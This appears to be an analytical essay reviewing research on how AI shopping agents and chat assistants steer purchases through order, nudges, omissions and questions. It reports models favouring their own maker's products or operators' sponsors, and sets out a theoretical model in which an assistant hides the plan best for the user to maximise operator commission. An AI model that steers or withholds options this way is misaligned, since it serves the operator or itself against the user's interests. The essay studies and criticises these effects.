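In the same study, the agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought others, and a model update could change those shares drastically. A stapler maker could lose much of its business after an update even if its stapler, price and rivals stayed the same.

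Newer models did not always choose better. In one test, the eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials and its successor GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 28.7%, compared with 6.7% for the older Claude 3.7. When one product was instead 1% cheaper, the failure rate fell from 63.7% for Claude 3.5 to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. In some failures, the model's output included a reason, such as having chosen the "standard" price.

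The researchers also simulated sellers' responses. They recorded a model's choices over 200 trials, picked one product at random from those with any sales, had a second model rewrite its description without inventing features, and ran the 200 trials again. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

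In 18 of the 24 pairings of category and model, the rewrite made no significant difference. The other six, with gains from 9.0 to 23.6 points, account for about nine-tenths of the total gain. A seller who rewrites a description should therefore expect no significant change, with a small chance of a large gain.

These figures come from 2025 models. The researchers' poster for a later version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, whose buyers include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, reports the same general pattern: position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored tags, a large reward for endorsements and gains from rewriting.

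The 2025 tests also left out models that reason at length before answering, because they are slow. This omission matters because Wadi and Ma found position effects on the final choice mainly when models used little reasoning. An operator who turns the reasoning down to save money may be increasing position bias without knowing it. In the headphone and coffee-machine trials of Buecheler and colleagues, the agent picked the first product 56.3% of the time, and about 65% when the added sentence had little influence. When it saw images instead of text, it picked by position almost every time. But in the hotel audit by Baig and colleagues, card order had little effect on most models. An agent's position bias seems to depend on the model, its settings and the format of the page, so buyers can learn little about one agent from a test of another.

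### Nudges aimed at agents

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave agents a simpler task, which was to put one of two products in the cart, with each product's page open in its own browser tab. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!". Software inserted a message on the first page, the second or neither, which makes 1,500 set-ups per model. They tested 17 models on the original pairs, on pairs with equal ratings, and on pairs with equal ratings and prices, for more than 80,000 trials. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the original pairs.

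The table shows how much each factor raised the chance of a product being chosen, in percentage points.

| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, with ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
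| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-4.1 Nano simply took the first product. When ratings and prices were equal, most of the other models favoured the page they had viewed second, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 47 points. This is the reverse of the bias Buecheler and colleagues found, possibly because an agent switching between tabs has read the second page more recently, while their agent saw both products at once.

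Cherep and colleagues partly overstate their case when they conclude that agents are "strongly biased choosers", more easily swayed than people on every measure. Preferring a cheaper or better-rated product isn't a bias in itself, although they cite research showing that customer ratings are a poor guide to objective quality. Several of the ten messages contain real information. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item, and "Final sale" means the buyer can't return the product. The most effective message, that the review site Wirecutter had named the product its top pick, would be a good reason to buy if it were true.

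The comparison with people is rougher than the table suggests. For people, only the nudge effect was statistically significant. The 9.4-point price effect was not, so its 95% interval must include zero and, if symmetrical, extend to about 19 points or more. That range would include the 15-point price effect for OpenAI's o3. People also never saw the pairs with equal ratings and prices. On those pairs, nudges moved 14 of the 17 models by about 10 to 60 points, but a person might also have used "best seller" as a tie-breaker. On the original pairs, GPT-5 responded to nudges about as much as people did.

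The evidence on stated preferences is more troubling for delegation. The researchers told six of the models something about the user, for example that they were on a tight budget or didn't trust experts. The agents treated a stated preference as a near-absolute rule. When told that the user valued expert recommendations, an agent followed the nudge almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. Most people who mention a budget mean that price matters more than usual, not that the agent should buy a much worse stapler to save fifty pence.

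### When many people use the same agent

People buy many different products because they differ in what they like, what they notice and how easily sales pitches persuade them. Suppose 1,000 people want a stapler and 300 of them would choose the most popular one themselves. If all 1,000 delegate to an agent that always buys the product it scores highest, and it scores this stapler even slightly above the rest, all of them get it.

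If models from different companies recommend the same products, the effect would spread beyond one company's customers. Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, compared the recommendations of frontier models in 161 product categories and found only 28 (17%) in which every model had the same dominant first choice. Models also tended to recommend their own maker's coding tool, such as Claude Code for Claude models, though some GPT models recommended Claude. The cause is unclear, but a user who delegates the choice of a coding tool would have trouble noticing this tendency.

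Speed may also decide who gets the sale. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where AI agents buy from businesses, the buying agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Affonso, who cites the study, puts the advantage of responding quickly at 10 to 30 times that of quality. If a fast seller gets 10 to 30 times as many sales as an equally good slow one, it takes 91% to 97% of their combined sales. People also stop at the first acceptable option, but usually to save effort, and an agent can compare a second offer with almost no effort.

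### Platforms and sellers that learn the agent's habits

Affonso's own simulation tests what happens when a shopping platform and its sellers both adapt to an agent. Six sellers offer products of different quality. In each round, the platform decides how much sellers' payments affect its ranking, which products get a badge and whether to add a decoy. Sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to tune their descriptions. The platform and sellers learn through Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that favours actions that have worked well before. The agent chooses using a logit formula like the one for ACES, with fixed bonuses for a high position, a badge, a tuned description and a helpful decoy.

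The measure is consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who adapts to the agent | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Buyers gain when only sellers adapt, because better products have higher margins in this model and their sellers can afford more tuning. The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both adapt. The platform decides which products get the favoured positions, and the sellers' tuning works best there. The platform and sellers don't have to communicate, so competition law, which mostly covers agreements, is hard to apply. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion".

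The simulation did not use a language model. Affonso based the agent's position effects on ACES and set them at eight to ten times the influence of quality and price, so a 29.4% loss from position bias alone is unsurprising. An agent as insensitive to order as most of those in the hotel audit would cause its user a much smaller loss. The simulated agent also has to buy one of the six products in every round, whereas a real customer who kept getting poor products could go elsewhere.

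In this model, the effect of the sellers' tuning depended on the ranking rule. When quality had at least a third of the weight in the ranking, the tuning left buyers 7% to 9% better off. It became very harmful only when the platform ranked by payment alone.

### The agent's habits become the user's taste

Economists call this general difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a house seller, hires an agent who knows more than they do and whose actions they can't fully observe. An estate agent on a small commission may prefer a quick sale to a slightly higher price. The textbook remedies are to pay the agent for results and to check the work.

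An AI agent can choose badly for its user even if nobody has paid it to, because the request leaves so much open. Suppose a user writes "buy me a good stapler" and the shop lists two in the same row that are equally appealing except for price and rating. One costs £8 and has 4.4 stars, and the other costs £16 and has 4.6. The ACES coefficients can be used to calculate the chance that each model buys the expensive one. For Claude Sonnet 4, the doubled price lowers the expensive stapler's score by 1.623 × ln 2 = 1.12, and the higher rating raises it by 4.913 × 0.2 = 0.98. The net score of −0.14 gives a 46% chance that the model buys it.

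| Who buys, and where the £16 stapler is | Chance of buying the £16 stapler |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same row | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same row | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, same row | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, £16 stapler in the row above | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, £16 stapler in the row below | 20% |

The user's words are the same in every row, but the choice of stapler depends on which company's model they use and, for Claude, even more on the shop's layout, which shifts the choice by about 54 points between the last two rows. Someone who staples ten sheets a week would probably want the cheap one, and someone who runs a busy office the other, but the agent can't tell from the word "good" which kind of user it has. The user will get a stapler that works and never learn that the model's own preference affected the choice. Neither textbook remedy helps much, because nobody can pay the model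 for results and the user hasn't seen the options it passed over.

An agent that knows more about the user can still make the wrong choice. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people do two shopping tasks with Amazon's Rufus. They then gave the same tasks to a "digital twin" of each person, an AI agent playing that person from a description. The twins matched the people well on whether to buy at all, but person and twin chose the same product in only about 2% of pairs.

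That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because Amazon sells so many versions of most things that two friends with similar tastes, or the same person on two different days, would often pick different ones. A different product may also suit someone just as well, and the study tested how well the twins imitated shoppers, not how well they served them. Still, the study gives no support to the idea that a model can use a short description of a person to work out which product they would choose.

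### Do agents protect users from steering?

The best argument for delegation is that agents are better placed than people to resist a shop's tricks. They don't get tired, and they can read every listing. Wadi and Ma, and Hashemi and colleagues, found that most of them depend less on rank than people do. The agents in ACES penalized sponsored products.

The penalty for sponsored tags protects users less than it seems to. Advertisers pay mainly for a better position, and the tag comes with it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the tag lowers a product's score by 0.135, but moving from the second row to the top raises it by 1.224, so the ad still roughly triples the product's odds of being chosen. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ad barely raises the odds, because the top row adds only about 0.34 and the tag subtracts 0.26. Agents also can't discount ads that carry no label. An agent that distrusts the shop's ads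 may still favour its own operator's sponsors, as most models did in the flight-booking experiments.

Reading more helps an agent when the right choice depends on facts in the listings, such as the lowest price for a particular phone, but the agent can't learn the user's taste in staplers that way.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* adds a theoretical argument for delegation. In its model, comparing two shortlisted products can lead a buyer to pick the worse one. If the agent buys the product itself, this distortion disappears because the buyer never makes the comparison, although the overall effect on buyers still depends on how the market adjusts. But the argument assumes that the AI already knows how much each buyer would pay for quality, which it can't learn from the request for a good stapler.

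### What a confirmation step gives back

Many people would want an agent to ask before it spends their money. If the agent shows one product and asks for approval, the user decides whether it is worth the money and can catch a wrong size, a surprising price or a two-year phone contract. But the user still doesn't see what the agent passed over. The request also makes the product a recommendation instead of a default purchase, and people often accept recommendations when they have no view of their own. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, about 90% of unsure students who got no feedback adopted the model's answer. If shoppers approved orders as readily, asking for confirmation would stop about one order in ten.

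Showing the user a shortlist gives them back more of the choice. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) models an AI that displays a few of a shop's products and leaves the final purchase to the customer. The AI's weights determine which products the customer sees, and the customer then chooses among them using their own weights. In the stapler example, if both staplers reach the shortlist, the user can decide whether 0.2 of a star is worth £8, and the shop's layout no longer determines the choice.

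A shortlist also has the user compare options side by side again, so order, wording and decoys can influence the choice as they would if the user were shopping without an agent. Whether a shortlist or a fully delegated purchase serves the user better depends mostly on how well the agent knows what they want. It can know enough to reorder the same printer paper on its own. For a first stapler or a phone plan, the benefit of the user comparing two or three options outweighs the risk of being swayed by how they are presented.

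## Random order, complete lists and clarifying questions as remedies

If users compare options themselves, the designer of an assistant can try to make the comparison neutral. Common proposals are to put the options in random order, list all of them, or ask users what they need before answering. Few researchers have tested these designs in chat, so most of the evidence comes from studies of ballots, browsers and shop shelves.

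### Random order on the ballot

Until 1975, California listed incumbents first on most statewide ballots. That year the state's Supreme Court struck down the rule and also held alphabetical order unconstitutional, so the legislature introduced a lottery. Officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of candidates in the first of 80 districts. In each following district, the candidate at the top moves to the bottom.

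Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this system to measure the effect of being listed first for 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. The table shows how many percentage points a candidate gained from being listed first rather than elsewhere on the ballot. In party primaries, the gain is a share of the party's own vote.

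| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The estimated effects of ballot order on the two main parties in general elections are indistinguishable from zero. Ho and Imai explain the pattern by the effort of learning about each candidate. A party label saves voters that effort in a general election, but it doesn't help in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. When users choose a phone plan, well-known brands may work like party labels, in which case order would matter most among companies the user has never heard of.

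Voters still favour the top name when ballot order rotates. A Republican in a primary gains about two points wherever she is listed first. But each candidate is first in about the same number of districts, so the gains largely cancel out in the statewide total. This matters because Ho and Imai estimate that ballot order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primary races. An assistant that shuffled phone plans would likewise give every company an equal share of first places, and no sponsor could buy the top one. But each user would still see only one order and could be swayed by it.

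Announcing that the order is random doesn't remove the effect either. California publicises its lottery, yet candidates still gain votes from being listed first. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) report the same advantage across more than 29,000 local elections in the state, where the order was also random. Many voters have presumably never heard of the lottery, so these results can't show what a clear notice next to the list would do.

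### Browser choice screens in Europe

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show phone users a choice screen, where they pick their default browser from a list in random order.

Before the rule took effect, Akesson, Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Can browser choice screens be effective?*, tested such screens on 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland, who set up a simulated phone or computer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, commissioned the study and employs two of its four authors. When Google's Chrome moved from first to fourth place, it lost 7 percentage points, or 11% of its share, which implies a fall from about 64% to 57%. The browsers pre-set on the devices lost 6 points, or 38% of their share, which implies a fall from about 16% to 10%. Firefox and Opera lost less. Random order therefore gives every browser the same chance of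 first place, but some browsers gain more than others from being first.

Participants were also more likely to choose the pre-set browser when the screen appeared only after they clicked on that browser (19%) than when the same screen appeared during set-up (11%). An assistant that discussed Plan A for several messages might similarly steer users towards it, even if it then listed all the plans in random order.

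The random order that Akesson and colleagues recommend still involves a decision about which browsers can come first. It shuffles the five biggest browsers among the first five places and seven smaller ones among the rest, so a small browser can never appear first.

The best evidence on browser choice screens in actual use comes from *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026), which compares Firefox use in 27 EU countries and 43 others. From 15 months after the EU rule requiring the screens took effect, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android phones than expected without the rule. Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Google showed it mainly on new phones. By a rough calculation, the gain among Android users who saw the screen was 33% to 68%.

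This doesn't show what random order contributed, because the screens also replaced a default with a question. The data cover only Firefox, a small browser whose users could double without much effect on the market, and two of the seven authors work for Mozilla. In the 2023 experiment, at least 70% of people who saw all 12 browsers still chose one from Google, Samsung or Microsoft. Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, argues that regulators assumed for over a decade that an earlier Microsoft choice screen had worked. He also thinks people have misread a study of Android screens as proof that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's share. Kandula (2026), in *Competition by Design*, describes the evidence on whether such screens change markets or help consumers as limited.

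Google's search engine choice screen requires users to scroll through the whole list before they choose. This should make them less likely to stop at the first acceptable option, though they can scroll past a name without reading it.

### What a shuffled answer loses

An assistant that shuffles a list of plans ignores what it knows about which one suits the user. With three plans, a random order puts the best one first a third of the time, so the assistant's own ranking is more useful if it puts the best plan first more often than that. Shuffling can also mislead users who take the list for a ranking.

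As a compromise, the assistant could rank the options that clearly differ, shuffle those it can't separate, and tell the user which are ranked and which are shuffled. Position influences choices most when options are closely matched, which is where the shuffle would apply. No trial appears to have tested this in chat answers.

### Complete lists

Listing every option prevents the assistant from leaving out Plan D, but the assistant still has to put the plans in some order and describe each one.

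A complete list also gives the user more to read. In the best-known experiment on this problem, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display drew 60% of passers-by and the smaller one 40%, but only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Of everyone who passed, under 2% bought jam when the larger display was out, compared with 12% for the smaller one.

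Later researchers disagreed about how general this "choice overload" is. A 2010 meta-analysis by Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of *d* = 0.02, practically zero, with large differences between studies. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman found that overload does occur, and is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want and they are trying to save effort.

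These results conflict less than they seem to, since effects that appear only under some conditions can average out to almost nothing. Many people who ask an assistant for help meet those conditions. Someone who pastes in ten phone plans is probably unsure what they want and hopes to avoid comparing all ten, so the near-zero average is a poor guide to that user.

The browser experiment is a counterexample. In it, 44% of participants preferred the screen with 12 browsers and full information, while 26% preferred the one with five browsers and the same information. The screens didn't significantly increase device setup time. But browsers are free and easy to describe in a line, and most people have already used one or two of those listed.

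Fully describing ten phone plans at 60 words each takes 600 words, or about two and a half minutes of reading. Fifty hotels would take over twelve minutes. Few people will read that much in a chat window, so the list could include Plan D without many users considering it.

Someone also has to decide which options a complete list includes. If a user pastes in ten plans, the list is fixed. If they ask for "a good phone plan", the assistant must decide whether to include prepaid cards, family contracts, small resellers and the option of keeping the current plan. The same problem arises with official lists. The browser experiment used 12 browsers, selected mainly by national market share. Companies must apply for a place on Google's choice screens in one of two periods a year, and the descriptions they write must follow Google's policy.

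Instead of listing every option, an assistant can give a short answer that states how many it left out and why, for instance that seven other plans offer less than 20 GB. The user can then ask about the rest, though there seems to be no trial showing how many people would.

### Questions before the answer

Clarifying questions can remove the steering that comes from a wrong guess, for example when an assistant asks how much data someone uses. But the assistant still chooses the questions, and that choice can affect what people care about. In the tent shop, shoppers went on favouring the criteria that a program had asked about.

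Questions about intentions can change behaviour too. In a 1993 study, Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein found that households asked whether they planned to buy a car in the next six months were over a third more likely to buy one than households not asked. For personal computers, the increase was 18%. Researchers call this the mere-measurement effect. However, repeated questions made people with little intention to buy even less likely to do so. A 2016 meta-analysis by Chantelle Wood and colleagues put the average effect of questions about intentions or predictions at about a quarter of a standard deviation, an estimate that selective publication may have inflated.

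An assistant that asks "When would you like to switch?" might encourage a user to switch when they only wanted to know whether their current plan was any good. No published experiment seems to have measured this effect for an assistant's questions.

The evidence is better on how clarifying questions affect the way people read the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed the replies. Each participant got one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one.

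| | Answer straight away | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the flaw | 38% | 30% |
| Average reading time | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The differences are statistically significant, except for the drop in people pointing out the flaw. The questions raised acceptance by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for flawed ones, so people became more accepting but not much better at telling the two apart.

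Whether this does more harm than good depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were flawed by design. If only one in ten were, the same changes would lead users to accept 13.5 more correct answers and 1.3 more flawed ones unchanged per 100 answers. Good questions may also reduce the number of flawed answers. But a user who mistakenly accepts a two-year contract may lose more than several others gain by not having to revise a good answer.

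People were less careful about topics the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with a flaw in one of those topics, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. In the smart-lock task, for example, participants could say they wanted to install the lock themselves and then get a recommendation that respected this but missed the one-week deadline. Zheng and colleagues think either that people felt the matter was settled once they had discussed it or that an answer matching their stated preference looked right. Their design can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could do so by having the assistant ask questions and then ignore the replies.

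Participants' trust in the assistant in general didn't change significantly, but they did report less need to double-check its plans.

### Whose interest randomized questions serve

In an article published by Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio argues that assistants steer people by which questions they ask and in what order. He recommends randomizing the order, which he calls the only way to guarantee "a minimum level of effectiveness" whatever the user's tastes. The paper behind the article shows that this randomness protects the assistant's interests rather than the user's.

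*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) analyses a theoretical model in which the assistant knows how much each item is worth to its operator but not how much the user would like it. The user doesn't know the items either. The assistant offers groups of items, and the user sees the average value of each group and picks the best one. This repeats until one item is left.

Suppose Plan A is worth £4 a month to a user, Plan D £9, and Plans B and C nothing. The assistant asks whether the user wants Plan A or something else. "Something else" is worth (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = £3 on average, so the user takes Plan A and never finds out about Plan D.

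An assistant that always proposed items in the same order could do very badly with some users, who would reject its first proposal and end up with the item that earns it least. Randomizing the first proposal limits this risk. In the optimal policy, each item that the assistant might propose first satisfies

*pᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) × πₙ/πᵢ = γ,

where *pᵢ* is the chance that the assistant proposes item *i* first, πᵢ is its payoff from that item and πₙ is its smallest payoff from any item. γ is the share of the best achievable payoff that the assistant can count on, on average, whatever the user likes. If four plans paid commissions of £60, £40, £20 and £10, the assistant would propose them first with probabilities of 47%, 41%, 12% and 0%, and γ would be 56%.

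The formula doesn't include the user's tastes, and the assistant never proposes the least profitable plan first, so the randomness helps the assistant steer users. Banchio and colleagues mention that the payoff could be safety or fairness instead of money, but the policy still serves whichever goal the operator has chosen.

The article covers the order of questions, but the best policy in the paper only asks questions of the form "this item, or something else?" Questions that narrow the field more gradually, such as whether the user prefers meat or fish, would give the assistant a weaker guarantee.

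The model does protect users somewhat, since they never end up with an item worth less than the average of all the items. The assistant also has good reason not to hide items if users can find them elsewhere and leave. But if users know nothing about the hidden items and take the recommendations at face value, the assistant does best by showing only the most profitable one. In this model, being able to go elsewhere protects users in a way that randomness doesn't. The result is purely theoretical, and real users can ask for a full list.

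### Reasons against, and the user's own view first

An assistant could also give reasons against its own recommendation. It would need to give the drawbacks of every option, since listing reasons against only one would favour the others. More explanation of the usual kind may not help. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Questions may work better. In a 2023 experiment with 204 participants, Valdemar Danry and colleagues found that people were better at spotting logically flawed statements when an AI framed its explanation as a question. There seems to be no trial that gives shoppers the same product recommendation with and without counterarguments and compares what they buy.

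Asking for the user's own view first has been studied more. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they relied on an AI's suggestions about food. In one, people made their own decision before they saw the suggestion. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an operator choosing by customer ratings would probably drop them.

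This remedy works only if the user already has a view. Someone who has just pasted in ten unfamiliar phone plans may pick one almost at random and then defend it. A prior opinion protects people from bad advice, but it can also make them discount good advice, as the students in Yaniv's study did.

### Swap audits

A swap audit measures how much order or wording steers choices by changing only that one feature and keeping everything else the same. The hotel audit and the headphone trials did this with models as the choosers, and an operator could do it with its own users.

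Smaller effects take more users to detect. An auditor needs about 570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 27%, like the one for first place in the Princeton ebook experiment. Detecting an increase from 30% to 31.4%, the size of the average effect in the government nudge trials, takes about 17,000 people per version. The operator of a popular assistant can easily run a test that large, but it would be expensive for anyone else. No operator of a major assistant appears to have published such a test of its answers.

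Ballot research shows how an audit can go wrong. Jon Krosnick, Joanne Miller and Michael Tichy reported in 2003 that being listed first instead of last raised George W. Bush's share of the California vote by more than 9 points in the 2000 presidential election. Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in the share of voters registered as Republicans, which ballot order couldn't have affected. The state had drawn the order only once and then rotated it from district to district, and the districts with Bush at the top happened to be more Republican. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other positions, his advantage shrank to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

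An operator would make a similar mistake by using one order in Britain and another in Germany, or one this week and another next week. Drawing a new random order for each conversation avoids this. Auditors must also account for the number of tests they run. If they test seven plans separately at the 10% significance level, and order has no effect on any of them, they have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of at least one false positive.

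An audit reduces steering only if the operator acts on the result, and the result doesn't show which version is better for users. The audit also covers only the differences between the two versions. If neither version mentions Plan D, swapping the order can't reveal the omission.

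## Whether any answer can leave the choice untouched

A swap audit can show that more users take Plan A when it comes first, but it can't show which ordering, if either, left users to make up their own minds. Thaler and Sunstein argue that someone who presents options to other people often can't avoid influencing their choices.

### The inevitability argument

*Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) describes the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. She could choose the order she thinks is best for her customers, one at random, or the one that would make them as obese as possible, but she has to put the food in some order. Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge* begins with a similar case about Carolyn, who runs the food services of a city's schools.

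Applied to an AI assistant, the argument has three steps:

1. An assistant that helps someone choose has to present the options in some way.
2. The way it presents them affects what some people choose.
3. So whatever answer it gives, the assistant affects what some people choose.

Whether presentation affects a choice is an empirical question, and the effect is stronger for some choices than others. In California's general elections, ballot order made no detectable difference to the two main parties' candidates. Nearly everyone who wants the cheaper of two otherwise identical phone plans will find it, whichever is listed first. Thaler and Sunstein claim only that such influence is "often unavoidable", though *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) puts it more strongly.

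The two premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion. If 42% of users take Plan A under one order and 30% under another, at least one order influenced people, but the other may have left everyone with the plan they would have taken anyway. Ruling that out requires knowing what those plans were.

Thaler and Sunstein also use "paternalism" in two senses. They define a paternalistic policy as one chosen to influence people's choices for their own good, but later describe paternalism as "effects on individual choices". A random order of dishes fits only the second sense, because it affects what people choose but isn't meant to influence them for their own good. So their argument supports the claim that influence is hard to avoid, but not that everyone who arranges options has to steer people on purpose.

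Requiring people to choose for themselves also affects what they choose. One example is the 401(k), a pension plan that many American employers offer. In a 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when a company began enrolling new employees automatically instead of waiting for them to sign up. An employer could avoid having a default by requiring a yes or no from everyone, but more people enrol under that rule than under sign-up, and fewer than under automatic enrolment. The rule also forces a decision on employees who would rather not make one. An assistant that lists ten phone plans and declines to recommend any does much the same to a user who asked for help choosing.

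### Menus and frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, give a formal way to describe the problem. In standard economic theory, a person's choice depends only on the menu, the set of available options. They add a frame, which is information that a person can observe and that has no bearing on a rational assessment of the options, such as their order or which one is the default. If c(*M*, *f*) is what someone chooses from menu *M* in frame *f*, there is a framing effect when

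c(*M*, *f*) ≠ c(*M*, *g*)

for two frames *f* and *g*.

This covers omissions too. In one of their examples, a person considers only the first *n* options they notice and picks their favourite. Suppose a user notices Plans A, B and D in that order, and likes D best, then B, then A. With *n* = 2 the user chooses B, and with *n* = 3 they choose D. All three plans are on sale in both cases, so an answer that names only A and B changes the frame without changing the menu.

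Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. Plan A's position is relevant information if the assistant listed it first because it had checked the coverage in the user's village, but only a frame if it comes first because the user pasted it in first.

A frame would be neutral for someone if it led them to choose what they would choose without any frame. But people always choose within some frame, since every list, for example, has an order. The standard for judging neutrality therefore has to come from something other than the person's observed choices.

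Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), try to judge which options are better for a person without using an outside standard. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. This rule never overrules a consistent choice, but it cannot rank two plans for people who are steered by their order and take whichever comes first.

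### What a 30-point gap reveals

Suppose an assistant compares two plans for thousands of users and lists the plans in random order. When Plan A comes first, 70% choose it, and when it comes second, 40% do. The table shows two populations that would each produce these figures.

| Type of user | With A first | With B first | Share if nobody avoids the first plan | Share if as many as possible avoid it |
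|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | A | A | 40% | 10% |
| Always chooses B | B | B | 30% | 0% |
| Takes the first plan | A | B | 30% | 60% |
| Avoids the first plan | B | A | 0% | 30% |

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out what such data reveal about preferences. They make four assumptions:

- The order doesn't change which plan a person really prefers.
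- Chance, or something equally unrelated to taste, decides who sees which order.
- People who would choose the same plan in either order prefer that plan.
- The order pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.

On these assumptions, the fourth column is correct. The 70% of users who ignore the order choose the plan they prefer, and 40/70 = 57% of them prefer Plan A. We can't infer the preferences of the other 30% from their choices. All of them might prefer A, or none, so the share of all users who prefer A lies between 40% and 70%.

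Without the assumption about direction, the last column is also possible. In that case, only one user in ten ignores the order, and the share who prefer A could be anything from 10% to 100%. In extreme cases, a majority can choose A under each order even though most users prefer B. For example, if 60% choose A when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, as few as 15% may prefer it.

The assumption that consistent choosers are right is also doubtful for AI answers. If both versions of an answer leave out network coverage, a user with no signal at home may choose the cheap plan each time and regret it. Goldin and Reck's method corrects only for the frame the experimenter varied.

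They suggest ways to learn more about the people who follow the frame. One is to find something, such as more time, that makes people less susceptible to it without changing their tastes. Suppose the 70% and 40% come from users in a hurry, and the figures for users with plenty of time are 60% and 45%. Of the users with plenty of time, 45% always choose A, 40% always choose B and 15% follow the order. More time therefore stopped 15 in every 100 users from following the order, and 5 of those prefer A and 10 prefer B. That narrows the share of users who prefer A to between 45% and 60%, because the preferences of the remaining 15 are still unknown.

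Goldin and Reck applied their method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. The default didn't affect 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of those employees wanted to be in the pension plan. Estimating what the rest wanted required a theory of why people stick with defaults. If employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have the same preferences on average, whether or not the default sways them, 70.9% of the rest wanted to join. If people stick with the default because little is at stake for them, the figure is 56.1%. Under either theory, most employees wanted the pension: 75.0% of the whole workforce under the first and 69.2% under the second.

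The assumption that order doesn't change preferences is safer for the pension plan than for an assistant. Goldin and Reck argue that employees didn't take the default as advice, because those the company hadn't automatically enrolled didn't move towards the default contribution rate. Users ask an assistant for advice, and some will read the order of its options as part of that advice.

### Four baselines

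To call an answer neutral, we have to decide what users who follow the order in which it lists options would otherwise have chosen. There are four plausible baselines for this, and whether the same answer counts as neutral depends on which one we use. In the table, "silence" means leaving something unsaid, as when a user asks how to add roaming to their current plan and the assistant explains how without mentioning a cheaper plan that already includes it.

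| Baseline | Share choosing Plan A that would count as neutral | Refusal | Silence about the cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never having asked | Whatever users without the assistant choose | Not neutral if it stops people looking elsewhere | Neutral |
| A random frame | 55% | Has no order to compare | Has no order to compare |
| An informed, unhurried chooser | Somewhere from 40% to 70% | Usually not neutral | Not neutral |
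| The user's later endorsement | Possibly anything from 40% to 70% | Depends on what the user learns later | Looks neutral, because the user never finds out |

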